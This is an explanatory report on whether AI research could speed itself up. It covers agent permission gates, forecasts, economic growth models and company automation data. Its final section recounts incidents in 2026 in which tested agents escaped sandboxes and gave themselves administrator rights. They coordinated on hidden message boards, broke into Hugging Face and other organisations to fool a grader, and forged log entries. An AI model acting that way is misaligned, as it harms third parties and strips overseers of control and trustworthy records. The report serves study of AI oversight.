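| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, gates where an agent must wait for permission slowed the superintelligent agent almost fivefold and the ordinary one by only about 1.6 times. The superintelligent agent wastes so little time on bad ideas that it spends most of its time waiting. Luuk therefore wants governments and companies to limit what AI systems may do and know, for instance by giving them as few permissions as possible and having several people approve critical actions. He thinks limiting intelligence is less useful, because nobody could reduce a system's intelligence in time if it improves quickly, and the other limits will work if it improves slowly.

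The ceiling of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If the ordinary agent's β is 0.009, the ceiling rises to 100 and the simulated speed-up without gates rises to about 55. Nobody knows where human researchers belong on this scale. Each agent's intelligence also stays fixed during a run, so no system gets better at research. Luuk replies that discoveries in his model make others possible, which he considers a small-scale form of self-improvement.

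Even a ninefold speed-up would fit three years of progress into four months, which is an intelligence explosion by most definitions. Luuk mainly argues against an older idea, a takeoff within days or weeks, and Chan and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on one that fast.

Luuk also accepts that his argument is weakest in purely digital fields, where tests run at the speed of computers. Most AI research is digital, and its nearest equivalent to a slow physical experiment is a large training run.

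Luuk makes a better case about new weapons or materials, because somebody has to build and test them. His advice on permissions holds however intelligent the AI is. It applies especially to AI companies, where, according to Sarma and colleagues, research agents already have an insider's access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Luuk admits that companies are under commercial pressure to grant broad permissions and remove checks.

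### Present harms deserve the attention first

In one piece, Brookings, an American think tank, accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous and that nobody has solved alignment. But it argues that because money and expertise are limited, governments and researchers should spend most of both on more urgent harms. Common examples of such harms are fraud, biased decisions and surveillance. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor and says that no donation influenced the piece.

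Others object to who sets the agenda. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) criticises journalists for hardly questioning the warnings from Anthropic's staff because they assumed that the people who make a technology know it best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying that critics get ignored or put in a "sceptics box". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is similarly suspicious of METR's November report on how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public.

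The Brookings ranking depends heavily on the danger being remote. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and so there was plenty of time. Fourteen months later OpenAI announced its automated research intern, which is at least some evidence that agents are close to that level, though it rests on the company's own measurement.

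The complaint about the agenda has held up better. It is a reason to check what insiders say, but it is not evidence that they are wrong, and some people who agree with the insiders have left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable".

Present harms also have the advantage that nobody has to forecast them, and a regulator with a small staff does have to choose between working on them and preparing for a loss of control. But the two overlap. When a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the incident is a present harm and also a small loss of control, so one reporting rule could cover both.

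### What the forecasters are forecasting

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive span more than twenty years. The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The Metaculus forecasts date from July 2026 and pool the predictions of the website's users. *AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The last forecast comes from NDTV's report, which quotes Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind.

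| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, through automated AI research | During 2027 |
| Turner, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Late 2027 to spring 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047 |
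| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because one question has stricter criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is also demanding. AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. AI systems could take over AI research, which is only one occupation, decades earlier. An expert could forecast 2050 by that standard and still agree with Chan and colleagues that AI may be carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

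The 2050 date also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who holds both views puts the chance of arrival by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their overall median is later than 2050.

Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Turner and *AI 2027* expect superintelligence about twenty years before the institute's experts expect something less capable, so they also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The early forecasts rely on some of the same evidence. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, the same trend that Chan and colleagues extend to 2028. If that trend breaks, both forecasts would be less credible.

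Interviews by Field and colleagues help explain why experts disagree, though they did not collect dates. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025: seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine in universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 doubted an explosive speed-up on technical grounds, so at least 11 of the 20 worried about automation shared that doubt.

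Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies attributed the difference to having watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Interviewees also mentioned that people who already expect such automation tend to join these companies, that the companies have investors to impress, and that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People's views therefore seem to depend partly on the pressures where they work, as well as on what they learn there.

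The sample was not random, and ten of the 25 came through personal connections or recommendations, some of them from the AI safety training programme that paid for the study. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal or government use. The abstract says 17 of the 25, but the text says half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

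### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. They did not have it in 2023. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) treats this kind of failure as evidence against the whole argument, noting that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement sixty years after Good's paper. By late 2026, still nobody had observed it in the strong sense of the term. But if an intelligence explosion begins only once AI does most of the research, there would be no sign of it before then, so its absence so far is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

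Sceptics have done worse when they predicted what AI would be unable to do. Brookings wrote in 2025 that language models showed "no signs" of the exponential improvement of earlier years, while the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every few months. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent test results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

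One of the company researchers in the interview study expected AI to need about five more doublings in task length, at four months each, to handle 40-hour tasks. That would take until spring 2027 and implies tasks of six or seven hours by June 2026. By then, Anthropic was crediting Mythos Preview with at least 16 hours, although METR's tests are unreliable at that length.

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something". He added that some of the most aggressive guesses of 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

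## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

When AI systems do AI research, each improvement gives a company better researchers, which should speed up the next improvement, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones, which should slow the next improvement down. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the first effect will be stronger, and many sceptics think the second will. Economists have used a standard model of these two effects to study why farming, drug development and computer hardware need more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

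### The feedback as an equation

Chan and colleagues write the model as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour from both people and AI systems. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

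In most industries, E depends on how many people companies hire. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If a software improvement halves the computing that each automated researcher needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that E grows in proportion to A. They assume the same for improvements that make AI systems smarter rather than more efficient, though they call this "potentially questionable". With E proportional to A, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if r, the returns to research effort (λ/β), is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

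In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of historical estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each time software quality doubles, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months because software improvements alone have recently been doubling the efficiency of training about that often. After about eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They round this up to nine doublings, which take 17 months.

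Chan and colleagues don't work through a case in which r is below 1, but the same equation covers it. If λ is 0.81 and β is still 1.01, then λ − β is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The last two columns below are calculated from the equation with values that they do not use.

| Time to double software quality | r about 1.4 | r exactly 1 | r about 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
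| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |

Nine doublings make the software about 500 times better in every column. An r below 1 would still allow that much progress, but over six years instead of a year and a half.

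This example counts time only from the point when AI does all of the research. Progress might also suddenly speed up then, before any feedback begins. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That is equivalent to a workforce of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, at a company that now employs thousands of people. But this assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and 20 million researchers would also need computing power for their experiments.

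### How far to trust the estimates of r

The central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if each researcher became more productive when others joined. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, β must be about 0.72. Progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

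Chan and colleagues describe several ways in which the estimates could be wrong. The most serious is that the data come from years when companies were also multiplying the computing power they used for training. Some ideas bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips. If so, r would be lower in a period when software improves but the stock of chips does not grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Beyond that limit, capabilities don't improve until the company gets more chips.

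Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that AI systems use. They also treat a smarter system as equivalent to more researchers, though one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Research labour is usually measured by the number of people publishing in a field, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

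Economists have also tested such models only on industries that improve by a few per cent a year. The equation may not hold at the rates in the worked example. If r stays above 1, the equation predicts infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. At some point r must fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

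The worked example leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. An AI company has to test its ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips as everything else. If a larger research staff can choose its tests better and so run fewer of them, a huge automated staff can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. But if every new idea needs its own large test, the staff will spend most of its time waiting for chips.

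Economists measure how easily research labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, labour can't do so, and Whitfill and Wu show that an intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. That would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

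Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how companies responded to prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute has become far cheaper relative to salaries, so a company that can easily substitute it for labour should have bought much more of it per employee. The four companies had done so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

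Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Because the models had grown so fast, the price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

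The data don't show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training runs, a ratio that came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate requires measuring the number of large experiments, but this assumption holds that number constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The definitions may differ, but a 27-fold gap shows that outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute.

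Whether automated AI research speeds itself up depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research might improve the extrapolations. But a small experiment may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Efficiency gains alone don't close this gap in size, because they make experiments and frontier training runs cheaper in the same proportion, and companies then train larger models.

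A company could also move chips from serving customers to research. Researchers mentioned this trade-off in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and one guessed that $100,000 of computing might buy research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Moving chips would speed up research, but only until there were none left to move.

### Data, human tasks and long training runs

AI systems have learned mostly from text and examples that people wrote. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got round this by post-training models on their own attempts. AI research suits this method because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training improved. Feedback is slower in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.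 A shortage of data might therefore limit AI's usefulness in many fields without preventing AI research from accelerating.

Tasks that only people can do are a simpler obstacle. If people must do a tenth of the work on a project, and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a growth model that separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and capability gains shrink the share of tasks that still need people. Running more copies of an AI that can't do the last tenth soon stops helping, so lasting acceleration depends on how quickly that tenth shrinks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Chan and colleagues cite other theoretical work in which fast enough automation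 of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks.

AI systems are already taking over parts of some tasks that humans still do. Cunningham and colleagues report a test by Anthropic in which AI systems and human researchers chose the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview made it 64% of the time in April 2026. In recent tests, models also generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when people had 8 to 40 hours, but the models often failed at complicated debugging.

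Long training runs are a problem especially for the fastest scenarios. A run can last three months or more, but in the worked example, software quality doubles in 2.6 months by the third doubling and in about two weeks by the ninth. Progress can be that fast only if companies keep improving an existing model through post-training, or if training becomes so efficient that a new model takes much less time. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but don't know how far either can go.

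### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback without waiting for full automation. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and a software-driven intelligence explosion would require it.

They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. A one-point improvement should make AI research more productive by some percentage. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency rise in step, as they roughly have in the past, algorithms become more efficient by the same percentage. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score, so a one-point improvement has to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 0.065) to produce another point.

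Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive in spring 2026, whereas in early 2025 there was no firm evidence that it helped at all. Over the same period Anthropic's models improved by about 16 points, and a gain of 9% a point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At that rate, each point of improvement produces a little over half of the next one, so the effect dies away. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be strengthening.

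They think four times is too high, and they point out that research needs more than labour, so the true gain was probably below 9%. But the threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that the return to research is 1. If the return were 1.9, the highest of the central estimates in Chan and colleagues' paper, the threshold would be about 8%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. The two papers measure returns differently, so this only indicates how easily the conclusion could change. Parker Whitfill also worked on the estimates of r, the study of compute and this calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common.

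Cunningham and colleagues also expect that AI may speed up some kinds of progress and not others. For example, if the programs that run calculations on a chip are at 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI agents can at most double their speed, and further gains have to come from somewhere else. Several such spurts could look like the start of an explosion and then stall. AI might also improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of AI research, but only slowly at messier work.

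### What companies have automated

Anthropic publishes a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. Even if the ratings are fair, Claude's share of the work may not match its share of the value, and the measure doesn't show how much faster the company is advancing.

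OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks by themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the results that the company published on 18 November:

| OpenAI's estimated success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

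The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. The November figures are evidence against his claim, but OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned what to ask for. Success also varied widely by task, with agents completing 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

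The same report contains some of the best public evidence on whether people or AI come up with the research ideas. Pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out the same day as the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

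This automation uses a lot of computing power. In October the average OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July that the share of research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research can also speed up because a company spends far more on it, so a faster pace alone would not prove that the acceleration sustains itself.

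### How much faster research has become

In August 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two.

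METR's investigators then spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. They based the doubling of speed they reported in November on scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Salvaggio attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, an estimate METR called substantially uncertain. METR expected fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon.

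METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that AI research has sped up, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of it. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration also depends on models that the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that, looking only at public models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

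Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, a doubling of productivity would pass the 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about four and a half points above Mythos 5. But a company whose researchers were really 12 times as productive ought to be advancing more than twice as fast, unless something other than their labour was holding it back. Either a bottleneck such as compute is already slowing progress a great deal, or the staff are overestimating their productivity. METR has good reason to suspect that they are overestimating. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found its staff survey to be weak evidence, because of the small sample, the framing, and the known difficulty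 of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR's measurements of task length, known as time horizons, are weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own research than people often assume. The horizons began growing faster in 2024, when AI systems contributed very little to AI research, so something else must have started the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, points to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of the total. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the budget. METR's tests are now unreliable for the best models, so the horizons can't show whether growth has slowed or sped up.

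A more direct test is to let an AI system improve itself and see whether the improved version is better at making the next improvement. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys such experiments. In limited settings, systems have improved the way they produce later updates, but no published study has established "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese explainer, describes a system called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. The improvements carried over to tasks it had not seen, but nobody showed that later versions were better at improving their successors. The explainer also covers OpenAI's "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The index measures how well a model can help with AI research, and because OpenAI has not published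 the tasks or their weights, a higher score isn't evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up.

### Measurements that would settle it

Almost all of the missing data is inside the companies, and existing reporting rules mostly don't require them to report it. The most basic item on Cunningham and colleagues' list of the data they want is how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how quickly each part is growing. Nobody outside the companies has figures for the agents' share. With those spending figures and the amount of computing used for recent models, economists could estimate the current return to research instead of extrapolating from data that mostly stops in 2024.

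Companies could find out whether compute is the bottleneck by randomly giving some teams more computing power and others more AI agents, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they say that doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a much larger automated staff won't achieve much more on the same chips. To learn how much a better model helps, a company could give it to a random half of its researchers and compare what the two halves accomplish, instead of asking them how productive they feel.

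Another METR assessment of Anthropic in a year would also help, if Anthropic published its research spending at the same time. A one-off gain from good coding tools would leave the pace at about twice the old rate. If the research is speeding itself up, the pace should keep rising even after allowing for the extra money and chips.

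## What the incidents of 2026 say about developers' control

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and their instructions did not allow it. Two other organisations soon reported similar but smaller incidents. Some people see these as the first cases of developers losing control of their systems, while others blame careless testing.

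The Hugging Face case is by far the best documented. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the findings of three researchers from outside OpenAI, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

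### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, no other route would count.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The agent could install software from an internal library that all the agents shared. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,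 which the public could already use.

Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

### Ten weeks of warnings

The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent in a training run left a note in the software library asking other agents for a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the library became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the library to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both uses at about that time, but the people who later handled the security response did not understand what the message board meant.

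On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the library as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the library, and responders found that agents had given themselves administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the library, which erased the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

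That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, which started a new board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 13 July about 1,200 of them had joined in.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. It had some agents recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets, for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, a few began signing messages cryptographically. But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as consent.

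On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers. METR counted 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined the attack. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 machines, copied four private collections of code, and took some private data and the keys to many internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

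OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected.

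Agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems finally alerted the company on 19 July. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. It told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note and ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

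OpenAI could still turn the agents off once it knew about them. It cut the test environment's connections and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. But it found one more version of the research model still running on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't rely on this method, because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag. They mostly used the board to work together on fooling that grader. METR concludes that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

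OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. METR's figures are consistent with both motives. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI system classified the agents, and METR had little time to check the results. But OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that many agents continued the attack days after finding the right flag, which fits METR's conclusion better.

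The agents were trying to fool a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

Neither investigation found that the agents had any aim beyond passing the test and helping other agents to pass it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them, after saying so, continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

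A few agents refused to take part. Others kept some limits while breaking larger ones. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. Yet agents on the same board soon broke into Hugging Face. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small tests. The agents aimed to deceive the automated grader, and METR saw only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

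OpenAI then looked for the origins of this behaviour in training. One task required an agent to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface did not allow. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Over one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and their unauthorised exchanges became more serious. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was running.

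OpenAI had been rewarding a model for habits like those the model showed in July, and found this out only when it reviewed the records after the break-in. This part of the story bears most directly on control over AI development.

### The other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

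The third case involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no real-world harm. He also points out that the same kind of accident had happened before.

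AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had not expected behaviour this severe and saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11–13 July | From April | 25–28 July |
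| Setting | OpenAI's internal hacking test | Hacking tests set up wrongly | Government hacking test with open internet access |
| Safeguards off | Hacking filters; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | No breakdown published in the press report | Some of the developers' safety filters |
| Harm | Private code, credentials and some data taken | Three organisations breached; malicious package ran on 15 systems | None known |
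| Detected or first reported by | Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
| Delay before disclosure | Three days after the attack ended (Hugging Face), eight days (OpenAI) | Three to four months after the earliest test | Seven days after detection |

### Carelessness or loss of control

The argument that OpenAI was negligent starts with the warnings it had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI already knew of the late May sighting and the June alarm when it restarted its tests, two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its systems. It had given persistent agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up, and it had not extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests.

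AISI made some similar choices. One possible cause it identified, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, was that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI also began its runs four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's later experiments also support this reading. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers' versions have, their tendency to attack outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI needs to show that the problem is fixable. A hundredfold drop might also be too small when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, because a single request for help started the July message board.

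Negligence explains why the agents got so far and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they tried. ExploitGym's instructions set limits, and the agents discussed those limits at length while looking for ways round them. Hundreds joined an attack that they could describe as out of bounds, partly because other agents were doing it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by finding flaws that nobody had known about. They did so again within two days of the repairs.

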